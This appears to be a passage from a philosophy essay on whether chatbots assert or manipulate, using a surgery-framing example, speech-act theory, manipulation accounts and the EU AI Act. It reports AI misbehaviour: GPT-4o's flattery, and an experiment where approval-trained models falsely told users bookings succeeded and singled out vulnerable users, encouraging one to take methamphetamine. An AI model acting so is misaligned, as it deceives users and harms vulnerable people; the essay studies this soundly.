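Nickel (2013) argued in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* that some machines are authors in a limited sense. One of his examples is Google Maps, which can direct a driver from Amsterdam to Irkutsk and mention a roundabout at step 110. Perhaps no person had ever considered those directions before. A thermometer's designer can predict its reading from the temperature alone, but no engineer determines the content of the directions so directly.

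A route planner cannot take responsibility for its directions, however, so Nickel divides speaking between the machine and a person or company. The machine supplies the content and form of the message. The person or company supplies its force, which is what the words are used to do, such as state or promise something. He compares this to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She works out the details in the shop, but anyone who wants to know why the family bought that flour should ask him. In Goffman's terms, she is the animator and partly the author, and he is the principal. Nickel adds that law and convention help determine who a machine's principal is, and that sometimes there may be none.

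His paper also describes a slant that people introduced. A coffee retailer pays the engineers of a navigation system to make it misstate the fastest route and guide drivers past the retailer's shops. The program still works out each route, and the retailer need not know which streets the directions will include. But the system's function is to state the fastest route, and somebody deliberately designed it to do otherwise. Nickel counts its directions as insincere, even though the program has no intentions.

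Nickel regarded the automatic summarisers of his day as channels for other people's messages rather than as authors, because they picked out whole sentences from a source and tidied them up. Language models no longer fit that description, because their summaries often change the slant of the original. The writer of the original did not choose the new slant, and the person who asked for the summary may not have wanted it.

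In *What Might Machines Mean?*, Green and Michel (2022) also argue that machines can perform speech acts under certain conditions. In one of their cases, which Williams and Bayne (2024) discuss in *Chatting with Bots*, a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. The department implicitly endorses whatever the system outputs, so it is clearly the principal. Williams and Bayne object that the case covers only systems that produce text on behalf of someone who has endorsed all of it in advance. No one has endorsed in advance everything a general-purpose chatbot tells a patient at home.

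Williams and Bayne also take up an objection from Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, who distinguish two kinds of proxy. Someone who reads out a script passes on the principal's assertion. A spokesperson with the freedom to interpret makes her own assertions about what the principal believes, so she has to meet the usual requirements for asserting something. A chatbot does more than read out a script, but if it is like a spokesperson, calling it a proxy doesn't avoid the question of whether it can assert anything.

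The distinction also matters for framing. A hospital that gives a receptionist a script with the line "90% survive" has chosen that framing. If it instead tells a spokesperson to answer patients' questions and she says "survive", she chose the framing, though the hospital may still be responsible for her choice.

### Whether anyone chose the sentence

Stone and Stojnić think that derived intentionality does not explain the output of today's chatbots. In the conversation about Guinzburg's essays, ChatGPT referred to them as "those pieces". No designer had decided that the reply needed to mention the essays or that "those pieces" was the right phrase for them. A rule in the weather program explains why the forecast omitted the wind, but the chatbot probably has no such rule for the word "survive".

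*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, an article on nonsite.org, offers a reply based on designers' general intentions. Its author and his son, both called Samuel, share an email account and receive messages from Bank of America addressed to "Samuel". Each message refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank had either man in mind. The article attributes this to an intention, shared by the bank and its customers, that such messages refer to particular people. Similarly, a thermostat that displays 70.3°F states a truth because people designed it to do so.

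On this view, ChatGPT's sentences can be true because its designers intended it to give true and relevant answers, and they largely succeeded. If an exact duplicate of ChatGPT arose by accident, without any training on human writing, its sentences would not be true.

This reply works better for truth and reference than for framing. An intention to give true and relevant answers fits "90% survive" and "10% die" equally well, so it cannot explain why the patient read one rather than the other. The bank's customer filled in a form that determines which Samuel a message is for, but nothing similar determines which label the chatbot should use. The designers' intentions would explain the framing only if the designers had wanted reassuring wording. If they merely knew that their rewards favoured it and did not change them, they would bear some responsibility for the slant without having intended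 it.

The GPT-4o update is even harder for the design account to explain, because OpenAI's written policy discouraged flattery. If the policy reflects what the designers intended, the flattery was a malfunction, like that of a thermostat that reads five degrees too high. That description seems fair, but then the designers' intentions explain what was wrong with the flattering answers, not why the model gave them.

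### Authors of the training text

The slant may instead belong to the people whose writing the developers used. Lederman and Mahowald considered whether a language model is like a library, which only passes on what people have written. A patient who finds "90% survive" in a library book can blame its author for the wording. But the chatbot's answer may not match any sentence that a person wrote, and its frame may reflect the habits of thousands of doctors and advertisers, none of whom were writing for this patient. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar difficulty when a model generates a new name for something, because the name seems to refer to that thing even though no human author has used it.

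*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects a close connection between ChatGPT and the original authors. It argues that training uses their posts only as data about which words follow which, just as someone could count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what Kant meant. Part of the article's evidence is ChatGPT's account of how it works. This is weak support, although the article acknowledges that the account comes from published descriptions, not introspection. The comparison with counting also understates what a model learns in training, which includes distinguishing different senses of the same word.

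Regardless of such details, Green points out that Koch thinks models inherit what names refer to but does not claim that they can also apologise or warn, even though the training text includes apologies and warnings. A model could similarly inherit the doctors' habit of writing "survive" without inheriting anyone's reason for it. The doctors influenced the chatbot's sentence, but they are neither its authors nor its principals. The same is true of the raters who liked upbeat answers, since they were judging other texts.

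### The user who asks

Users sometimes choose the frame themselves. A patient who asks "How many people survive this operation?" has practically asked for the survival rate. A doctor who tells a chatbot to write a leaflet that plays down the risks has chosen its slant, and if she hands it out, she becomes its principal. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) accept in *AI assertion* that people can use AI systems in this way to generate assertions on their behalf.

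This does not cover the patient who simply asks about the risks. He chose the topic but not the label, and it would be strange to say he misled himself.

### The operator and the Grok prompt

A company that offers a chatbot can write instructions hidden from users, as Smith and colleagues did in their experiment. In a well-known case outside the laboratory in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects.

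xAI said publicly that someone had changed Grok's instructions on 14 May without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change violated its policies, and promised to publish Grok's instructions and prevent employees from changing them without review. It did not name the person responsible.

If xAI's account is correct, this slant had a human author. The model composed the replies, but a person wanted them to take a particular line. That person may not have wanted Grok to raise the subject in unrelated conversations, so part of the selection may still have been unintended. The author and the principal were also different here, because xAI disowned the instruction but still had to answer for what Grok wrote.

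The trouble with Grok came from a sentence in its instructions, which anyone with access to them could find and delete. No one had written an instruction telling the updated GPT-4o to flatter users, so OpenAI could not remove the flattery that way.

### The character the model plays

Murray Shanahan and his colleagues suggest describing a chatbot as playing a role. Its instructions and the conversation so far set up a character, usually a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text as that character would. We can then say that the character wants to reassure the patient without saying that the model wants anything, just as we can say that Hamlet wants revenge without saying that the actor does.

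Mallory (2023) proposes a related view, that people who talk to chatbots are playing a game of make-believe. They treat the chatbot as a speaker much as children treat a cardboard box as a fire engine, but they can still learn real facts from the game. Williams and Bayne object that, on Mallory's view, a chatbot is just a better prop than a calculator, with no deep difference between them. They think chatbots are closer to human speakers than calculators are, and not just in appearance.

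Even if role-play is a good description, it does not identify anyone who could answer for the text. Nobody wrote the assistant's lines the way Shakespeare wrote Hamlet's. But developers and operators shape the character, so a patient who objects to its reassuring manner would have to complain to them.

### Who answers for a misleading selection

Some philosophers explain assertion more by the responsibilities a speaker takes on than by what she intends. Someone who asserts that 90% survive should be ready to defend the figure, explain where it comes from and withdraw it if it proves wrong. Williams and Bayne observe that advanced chatbots already behave this way to an impressive degree.

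Butlin and Viebahn argue that behaving this way is not enough. In their view, an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe things, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. They think that models tuned for correctness may meet the first requirement but fail the second. As Williams and Bayne explain, sanctioning a speaker involves three conditions:

1. Other people keep track of how credible the speaker is.
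2. The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users can keep track of a chatbot's reliability, and tuning on people's ratings might make a model sensitive to their assessments. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything, so losing credibility is not bad for them. They imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after users report enough wrong readings by pressing a button. It meets the first two conditions, since users track its reliability and it responds to their reports, but it would be odd to say that anyone had sanctioned it.

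Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters", meaning that they meet only some of the requirements for assertion, or meet them only partly. They compare chatbots with a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. She may not be fully asserting that she went to the zoo, but she is doing something similar. Green and Michel, whom they quote, doubt that speech acts come in degrees.

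Even if Williams and Bayne are right about this, their view does little to settle who is responsible. People correct a toddler who gives a misleading answer, but if her answer matters, they expect an adult to check it.

Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that treating chatbots as proxies cannot fill the responsibility gap. He thinks responsibility for what a chatbot says seems to belong to the chatbot itself, so either chatbots do not really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that if nobody can hold a machine responsible, there are limits on when its outputs can give people a reason to believe something. A patient has a reason to believe a surgeon partly because she has to answer for what she tells him. On this view, he would need some other reason to believe a chatbot, such as its record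 of accuracy or an organisation that stands behind it.

Courts have started to assign responsibility for model text, though philosophers still disagree about who bears it. On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany ruled against a cosmetic surgery clinic whose chatbot had credited the clinic's two managing directors with specialist titles they did not hold. Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, reports that the court ordered the clinic to stop and that the judgment was not yet final. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, and its ruling is consistent with a Canadian decision from 2024. Nickel had foreseen this kind of defence. He imagined a company whose ticket-selling system missed a price rise. The company then claimed that the sales were not binding because they did not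 reflect its intentions.

The clinic's chatbot made false statements, whereas "90% survive" is true. A surgeon who commits herself to that sentence can defend its accuracy against any challenge, even if she has left out the five-year figure. But she can still face sanctions for the omission, since a patient who later discovers it is likely to trust her less.

If a chatbot left out the same figure, the loss of trust would hurt the people who depend on its reputation. For a chatbot on a clinic's website, that includes the clinic, which could also correct the answer by instructing the chatbot always to give both the survival rate and the five-year figure. The clinic would then be an author of the selection as well as its principal. For the chatbot the patient used at home, the best candidate for principal is the developer. It chose the rewards, though not the word "survive", and it can test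 the model for this slant and retrain it. Its responsibility is more like a manufacturer's for a faulty product than a speaker's for her words.

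## Manipulation with and without an intention to manipulate

A patient who later learns the death rate and the five-year figure might complain that the chatbot manipulated him. The developer could answer that nobody meant to manipulate him and that the model has no intentions. Whether that is a good answer depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers have several competing accounts of it.

Robert Noggle's 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation begins with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his own idea, make her feel guilty, nag her, or threaten to withdraw his friendship. People call all of these manipulation. They are neither rational persuasion nor coercion, but neither is dressing up for a job interview, which hardly anyone would call manipulative. A good account has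 to explain what Irving's tactics have in common that distinguishes them from dressing up for an interview.

### What manipulators do to people

Some philosophers think that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would bypass it completely if it worked the way people imagine. But Tonya can still reason while Irving nags her, so most versions of this view don't require a complete bypass. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits framing, since a patient can see the word "survive" without seeing how it affects him, but it doesn't fit nagging or guilt trips, which are easy to notice.

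*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies. Buyers may know exactly what the agent is doing, but the tactic still seems manipulative. Klenk also objects that if manipulation ends as soon as people notice it, the burden of preventing it falls on the victims.

Massimo Renzo proposes that manipulators use a person's ability to respond to reasons, but interfere with it so that the person responds badly. This account is narrower than one that counts every non-rational influence as manipulation, which would wrongly include graphic pictures of the harm smoking does.

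A second group of accounts treats manipulation as trickery. Noggle argued in 1996 that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also fall short if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Iago manipulates Othello in this sense by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. Peer pressure is harder to explain this way, because a teenager who smokes to avoid his friends' scorn may be right about what they will think of him.

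Other philosophers link manipulation to pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs the drug, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The doctor's pressure is weaker than coercion and different from persuasion. Most philosophers who discuss such cases claim only that some manipulation is pressure, since Iago manipulates Othello with hardly any.

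Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure wouldn't explain why we use one word for both. Noggle now suggests that both work by inducing mistakes. On this view, a person who gives in to pressure makes the mistake of acting against his own better judgement.

Shlomo Cohen (2025) doubts that any definition of manipulation will work. He thinks we call an influence manipulation when it seems right to describe the influence as operating a person like a mechanism. The description fits better when, for example, the influence exploits a psychological weakness, conceals how it works, or departs from what people expect in the situation. No feature is necessary, and an influence can be more or less manipulative.

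These accounts differ about how the influence works. Most can be stated with or without the requirement that the manipulator have an aim. The last column of the table gives possible versions, not all of which have defenders.

| Account | Intention-based version | Influence-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Someone intentionally influences a person in a hidden way | The person doesn't notice how something influences him |
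| Trickery | Someone tries to give a person a faulty belief, desire or emotion | Something gives him one |
| Pressure | Someone deliberately applies pressure short of coercion | The person faces such pressure, whatever its source |
| Cluster | An intention to work on a person like a mechanism makes the label more apt | Enough other features can make the label apt without that intention |

### A frame nobody can avoid

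Suppose the surgeon says "90% survive" because she thinks the operation is best for her patient and expects this wording to help him agree. This is a nudge, a gentle and deliberate influence meant to improve someone's choice. Some defenders of nudges argue that it isn't manipulative, because she had to word the odds one way or the other.

Noggle replies that unavoidable jostling on a packed underground train doesn't excuse shoving a rival out of the door. This works against the surgeon who chose her frame for its effect, as the passenger chose the shove. It doesn't show that the frame alone is manipulative, since a passenger could also knock the rival off the train by accident, much as the surgeon with the fixed habit might sway a patient without meaning to. To use the reply against a chatbot, we would need to tell a shove from ordinary jostling without referring to what anybody wanted.

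A doctor can avoid choosing which way to influence a patient, even if she has no neutral way to present the figures. She can give both figures and toss a coin to decide which comes first. The order may still influence the patient, but she hasn't chosen it for that effect.

The accounts give different reasons for calling the nudge manipulative. On the hidden-influence view, the reason is that the patient doesn't notice the label's effect on him. On the trickery view, what that effect is matters. Sher and McKenzie's work suggests that hearers take "survive" as a sign that the rate is better than expected. If so, a surgeon who uses it for a disappointing rate may give her patient a false belief. But Noggle's 1996 account concerns what the influencer regards as faulty, and the surgeon may sincerely think that a hopeful patient sees his prospects correctly. She also applies no pressure. On Cohen's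 view, it counts slightly in her favour that patients expect doctors to quote survival rates.

Even if the nudge is manipulation, it may not be wrong on balance. In another of Noggle's cases, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner, and Irving manipulates her to keep her from going back. One can approve of what he did and still think it would have been better to help her some other way.

### How much of an aim is necessary?

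On Marcia Baron's account, a manipulator aims to get someone to do what he wants and is reckless about how he does it. He need not be aware that he has this aim, and he need not plan to mislead anyone.

Kate Manne supports a similar view with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks neglect her. The presents seem to be a manipulative attempt to make them feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Manne even thinks that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to. Some young children also seem manipulative before they can form complicated intentions about other people's minds, which supports a weaker requirement.

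Joan's presents still seem to have a purpose, even if she would deny it. Anne Barnhill defines manipulation without mentioning purpose, as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion, typically in ways that are not in the person's interest. Allen Wood wants "manipulation" to refer to objective facts about a situation, and connects it with Marxist ideas about ideology. An ideology can keep workers compliant even if nobody invented it for that purpose.

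If manipulation requires an unconscious aim, a chatbot would be excused only if it had no aims. GPT-4's behaviour in the banana game gave some evidence that it had a goal, though the researchers had supplied it. There is no comparable evidence that a chatbot wants a patient to consent to surgery.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more ordinary example, a program that tests variations of a website and keeps those that lead more people to buy something or stay longer. The website could end up with features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One could say that manipulation doesn't require an intention, or that it does and the program's influence only resembles manipulation. A compromise is to ask whether the designers took enough care to prevent manipulation. On that view, releasing the GPT-4o update without a test for sycophancy would count against OpenAI.

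### When the influence explains the behaviour

Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson argue in *Manipulative Machines* (2022) for an account of manipulation that does not require intentions. The main difficulty for this account is excluding accidental influence. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, their short version of the argument, describes a man called Daniel who, through another person's influence, suddenly wants to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship. The influence bypasses his reasoning, but the other person hasn't manipulated him. Similarly, a streak of mud that frightens a woman called Jane doesn't manipulate her.

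Their solution is that a behaviour or feature manipulates someone only if it occurs partly because it tends to have that influence. The mud doesn't meet this condition, since its tendency to frighten people doesn't explain why it is there. But suppose a machine splashed mud at random on the gates of an estate and kept repeating the patterns that made walkers turn back. The repeated patterns would meet the condition, even though the machine has no concept of fear.

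This criterion supplies the missing distinction between manipulation and incidental influence, but it can't be the whole definition of manipulation. If Millikan is right, people keep using the word "dog" because of its effect on hearers, yet saying "dog" isn't manipulation. The influence must also be of a suitable kind, such as one that bypasses or distorts reasoning.

Suppose the chatbot says "survive" only because the doctors whose writing it learned from usually did. If the doctors had no reason for the habit, the word's effect on patients doesn't explain why the chatbot uses it, and the chatbot isn't manipulating anyone. But a model also learns from advertisements, whose writers may have chosen the word because it attracts patients. In that case, the word's effect on patients explains why the advertisements use it, and the advertisements partly explain why the chatbot does. It is unclear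 whether this indirect link is enough for manipulation. If it is, a model can manipulate a reader by repeating a phrase that someone else chose to manipulate others.

The case is stronger when training kept a frame because raters liked it. In the invented example of reward tuning, the model used "survive" in 40% of the cases with disappointing rates before tuning and in 83% afterwards, so tuning accounts for about half of the later "survive" answers. If raters liked the word because it reassured them, its tendency to reassure people partly explains why this patient read it.

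But the raters weren't deciding whether to have an operation, so the word's tendency to make people consent played no part in their scores. On the most natural reading of the condition, the chatbot may therefore manipulate the patient into feeling reassured but not into having surgery, even if he agrees to it because he feels reassured. If a clinic tuned a chatbot on how many patients booked an operation, the condition would cover the patients' decisions too. It would also cover the persuasion experiments in which a reward model chose replies for their predicted effect on opinions, provided the replies influenced people in a suitable way.

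The condition makes manipulation depend partly on history. Two chatbots could give a patient the same answer for the same immediate reasons, and only one would be manipulating him. The patient can't see this history, and the developer may not know it either. Retraining a model without the suspect reward would help show whether the influence explains the wording.

Some people will find it odd that history matters so much. Carroll and colleagues point out that a model with random settings has an extremely small chance of behaving in the most manipulative way possible, and they conclude that manipulation doesn't require an incentive in training. Pepp and her colleagues would have to say that such a model is like the mud. That seems right to me for a single fluke, but it would hardly help the person affected.

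### Whether a model can be indifferent

In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) defines manipulation as influence that has a goal, but whose method is not explained by the purpose of revealing reasons to the target. Unlike a persuader, who tries to show people why they should do something, a manipulator uses whatever works.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a politician who doesn't care about the environment but finds that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins the election. Klenk still counts her as a manipulator because she would have used any other method that won votes. By this standard, the AI systems that persuaded people with facts could be manipulative even when every fact was correct, if they used facts only because facts worked. Others may think that voters who receive good reasons can object only to the politician's character.

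Indifference is normally an attitude. A doctor can be indifferent to whether her patient understands the risks because she is capable of caring. If a model cannot care about anything, it isn't indifferent in this sense. But Klenk interprets both parts of his account in terms of function. The function of a "watch next" feature is to keep people watching, and that doesn't include showing them reasons to watch. On his account, the feature is therefore manipulative, whatever its designers intended and whether or not it has a mind.

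The test risks counting every chatbot as manipulative, since predicting the next word isn't a way of revealing reasons either. Klenk acknowledges this risk and says it would blur the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses. It helps to apply the test to particular choices rather than to the whole system. If training rewards correct answers, that can explain why the chatbot puts the figure at 90% rather than 95%, and a correct figure gives the patient a reason. But accuracy can't explain why it uses "90% survive" rather than "10% die". If the only explanation is that raters liked that wording, the choice of wording is indifferent in Klenk's sense, even though the choice of figure isn't.

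Klenk suggests detecting indifference by comparing a system's output with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. For the patient, that output would probably include both labels and the five-year figure. The comparison is useful, but people would have to agree on which reasons the patient needs. An answer may also omit the five-year figure simply because he asked for a short one.

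In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk also distinguishes manipulative behaviour from manipulated behaviour. He argues that a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the relevant way, and that technology can enable such injustices. Without first finding a manipulator, one could then call the patient's choice manipulated.

### Bullshit

Indifference is also central to Frankfurt's account of bullshit, the term that Liang and colleagues borrowed. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't. Frankfurt's example is a speaker who praises America's founders on the Fourth of July. He wants his listeners to think of him as a patriot and isn't trying to deceive them about history.

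Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this account to chatbots in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for the truth. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because it is designed to produce text that looks human rather than to convey information. Whether it also produces hard bullshit depends on whether it can have intentions. They prefer the term "bullshit" to "hallucination", which suggests that the program normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it.

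The argument applies better to a model trained only to continue text than to one that developers also reward for correct answers. Rewarding accuracy doesn't make a model care about the truth as a person might, but it does make truth part of why the model says what it does. Training can also make what a model says depend less on the truth, as it did with Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant.

Klenk regards bullshit as one kind of manipulation. The patient's case shows that the wider category is necessary, because a chatbot could be perfectly reliable about the truth and still always choose the more reassuring of two true sentences.

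### Definitions for engineers and auditors

Developers need definitions that they can test. Kenton and colleagues proposed one in 2021 that avoids the question of intent. As Carroll and colleagues and Klenk describe it, a system manipulates a person if the person's response benefits the system and the system bypassed their reasoning, gave them a faulty mental state or put them under pressure. A response benefits the system if it serves the system's objective, so a thumbs-up that raises its reward would count.

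This definition combines the main philosophical accounts and, like them, is broad. A sad story might count as manipulation if it plays on readers' emotions and they reward it. Kenton and colleagues accepted that the definition might be too wide, but reasoned that a safe design should guard against too much rather than too little. Klenk replies that different kinds of manipulation need different remedies. For example, a warning may help against hidden influence but not against pressure.

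Carroll and colleagues (2023) focus more on how a system behaves. They call it manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. Because of the words "as if," a researcher can apply the definition without deciding whether the system has a mind.

They suggest finding incentives by diagramming how a system's actions affect its reward. The system has an incentive to influence someone if a path from its actions to its reward passes through that person. If the reward comes from users' ratings, the path runs from the answer through the user's state of mind to the rating. If it comes from paid raters, the path runs through them, and a patient who later reads the answer isn't on it. Training a system on rewards over a longer period can create further incentives. A video recommender can't make someone addicted with a single video, but it might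 do so over many if it is rewarded for all of them.

Covertness and harm are also hard to measure. Asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes. Measuring harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the system, and people's beliefs and preferences change even when nobody manipulates them. One could try to estimate those changes, but for a patient this might mean comparing the chatbot with a leaflet that is also slanted.

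In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) calls a statement manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions (roughly, if they were well informed and could think the matter over). He calls it deceptive if it leads them away from the beliefs they would endorse under those conditions. Neither definition refers to aims or incentives. He also argues that AI-generated content should meet a stricter standard than we usually apply to people.

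On this view, if most well-informed patients would choose the operation, saying "survive" doesn't manipulate them, since it leads them towards that choice. Even a surgeon who deliberately exploited the label wouldn't be manipulating them, which seems too generous to her. Yet an honest mistake could count as deception. This may be acceptable in a standard for products, because a manufacturer has to correct a dangerous fault even if it was accidental, but it is quite different from what people normally mean by "deception".

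Auditors have begun to use similar standards for deception. The rubric in *ASSERT* (2026) covers material misrepresentation, including omissions and unjustified agreement with the user as well as false statements. Misrepresentation is material if correcting it would plausibly make a real difference to what the user understands, relies on or decides. If a patient asked about his chances over five years and the chatbot gave only the 90%, the omission would probably qualify. The choice of label alone might not, because it creates no false impression unless the patient draws a wrong conclusion from it.

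The table applies some of these accounts to a patient swayed by the word "survive", assuming that the model has no aims of its own.

| Account | Frame copied from human writing | Frame kept because raters liked it |
|---|---|---|
| Noggle (1996), Baron | Not manipulation, because nobody is trying to influence the patient | Not manipulation, for the same reason |
| Pepp and colleagues | Perhaps, if the original writers used the frame for its influence | Perhaps, as regards reassuring him |
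| Klenk | Unclear, since copying may not have the function of influencing anyone | Probably, if only liking explains the choice |
| Kenton and colleagues | No, unless the patient's response benefits the system | Only if responses like his count towards the reward |
| Carroll and colleagues | Only if the system acts as if it were trying to change him covertly | The same |
| Tarsney | Yes, if the frame leads patients away from an informed choice | The same |

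### Training on users' approval

A 2024 experiment produced behaviour that would count as manipulative under most of these accounts. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models to get approval from simulated users, in settings such as therapy conversations and travel booking. Some models learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. In one therapy conversation, the simulated user was recovering from addiction, and the model encouraged them to take methamphetamine.

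Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulative tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A developer who tested only typical conversations could easily have missed this. Further safety training, or using another model to filter out bad answers during training, helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation.

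Here the tactic persisted because of its effect on the same kind of user who later encountered it. This satisfies Pepp and her colleagues' condition much more clearly than the raters' preference for "survive" does. The users' responses also increased the reward, as Kenton's definition requires, and the advice about drugs led away from anything a well-informed person in recovery would endorse. An account that requires an aim could still not count the tactic as manipulation, unless adapting to vulnerable users is enough to show an aim.

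The researchers simulated the users and made some of them easy to manipulate, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such a reward, not how often this happens in practice. Later evidence is consistent with the result, including the paltering that Liang and colleagues found in 2025 and the flattery that real users got from the updated GPT-4o. Neither case showed a model singling out vulnerable people.

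### The European rule

The EU's AI Act also refers to both aims and effects. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The techniques must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also cause people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

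"Purposefully" suggests a rule based on intention, and "or the effect" suggests one based on influence. One way to reconcile them is to read "purposefully" as describing the technique and "the effect" as describing its result. On this reading, a company that deliberately uses a manipulative technique can't defend itself by saying it didn't mean to distort anyone's decision. But this doesn't settle how the rule applies when a model has learned the technique without anyone wanting it to.

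The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 already contained both expressions. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) objected that the draft left the key terms undefined. They proposed using incentives, intent and covertness to identify purposeful manipulation. They would judge intent from a system's behaviour, which would separate a systematic pattern from a chance result without requiring a human-like mind. They also proposed defining a decision as informed only if it is free of manipulation. This makes the rule circular, because the rule identifies manipulation partly by its effect on informed decisions.

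The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret "purposefully manipulative techniques" broadly, as techniques that are designed to influence people, or objectively aim to, in a way that undermines their autonomy. They note that a system may learn to manipulate without any human intending it, either from examples in its training data or because manipulation gets better feedback. The Act's recitals also say that a provider or deployer need not have intended to cause significant harm. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which could still interpret "purposefully" more narrowly.

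Even on the broad reading, the patient would struggle to prove that "90% survive" broke the rule. He would have refused the operation if the chatbot had said "10% die", but that wording might have swayed him too, so it doesn't show what he would have decided without distortion. He would also have to show significant harm, which is hard if the operation was a reasonable choice. His case would be stronger if the chatbot had left out the five-year figure, because he could then point to missing information that would have let him make an informed decision.

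## How well the distinction holds in hard cases

The surgeon who says "survive" to get consent chooses the word deliberately. Few speakers are that deliberate, and some AI systems now pursue a goal over many steps and try to persuade a particular person. Both facts make the distinction between human and machine communication less clear.

### Planning before speaking

Willem Levelt's model of speech production, which has shaped much of the psychology of speaking, starts with the intention. *The Role of Sustained Attention in the Production of Conjoined Noun Phrases* lists the three planning stages that he and his colleagues placed before articulation: the speaker decides what to express, finds a suitable word, and then works out its form. *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring* (Lind, Hall and colleagues, 2014), which is critical of the model, quotes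 Levelt as calling a communicative intention "the mother of each speech act". Levelt left aside the question of where intentions come from.

Slips of the tongue support the idea that people plan ahead. Someone who says "cuff of coffee" has used the "f" of "coffee" too early, so she must have already started preparing the later word. People also begin planning a reply while they are still listening, according to *Timing in Conversation*. Neither finding shows that speakers settle everything they mean before they start speaking.

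Daniel Dennett proposed a rival model in which several possible wordings compete within a fraction of a second, and a loose "mind-set" limits which of them can win. No central planner supplies a finished message, and speakers often find out exactly what they are saying as they say it. On this model, the surgeon might begin with only a vague wish to answer kindly, and "90% survive" might win without her ever comparing the two labels.

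This sounds a little like a language model choosing among tokens. But Dennett's competing wordings depend on what the speaker currently cares about, however vaguely, whereas a chatbot's preference for "survive" may only reflect habits from training.

### Hearing a different word

In *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) tested what happens when people say one word and hear themselves say another. They gave 78 Swedish speakers a Stroop test, in which the correct answer to the word "green" in grey letters is "grey". Participants heard their own voices through headphones that blocked most outside sound. Four times in 250 trials, the researchers tried to replace the participant's word with a recording of the same participant from earlier in the test, swapping "grå" (grey) and "grön" (green). They then asked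 on screen, "What did you say?"

Participants detected only 32% of the swaps with nearly perfect timing, and very few were certain about what had happened. They detected 55.5% of the swaps with worse timing.

In 85% of the undetected cases, participants believed they had said the word they heard. In 38.5%, they reported that word when the question appeared, and in 16.5%, they corrected their supposed mistake aloud. In another 29.7%, they answered with the word they had really said, but later told the researchers they thought they had made an error.

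Critics recalculated the detection rate from all the swaps and got 73%. In *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension*, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2015) replied that people who have caught one swap start looking for others, so later trials are weak evidence about everyday speech. The detection rate for the first swap each participant encountered, which avoids this problem, was 38%. The critics also thought that the Stroop test leaves people too little attention to monitor themselves. Lind and colleagues answered that the test makes monitoring unusually easy, because every trial has a correct answer that the participant has just seen.

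The researchers take the results as evidence that speakers partly infer what they meant from what they hear. The results don't show that the speakers lacked intentions, because the researchers analysed only trials in which participants had named the right colour. Those who were mistaken went wrong afterwards, when they claimed a word they hadn't chosen, much as Claude models claimed a planted word after a researcher altered their earlier activity.

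The experiment also used single words that sound alike, and the instructions left participants almost nothing to decide, so it provides little evidence about how a surgeon comes to frame a risk.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

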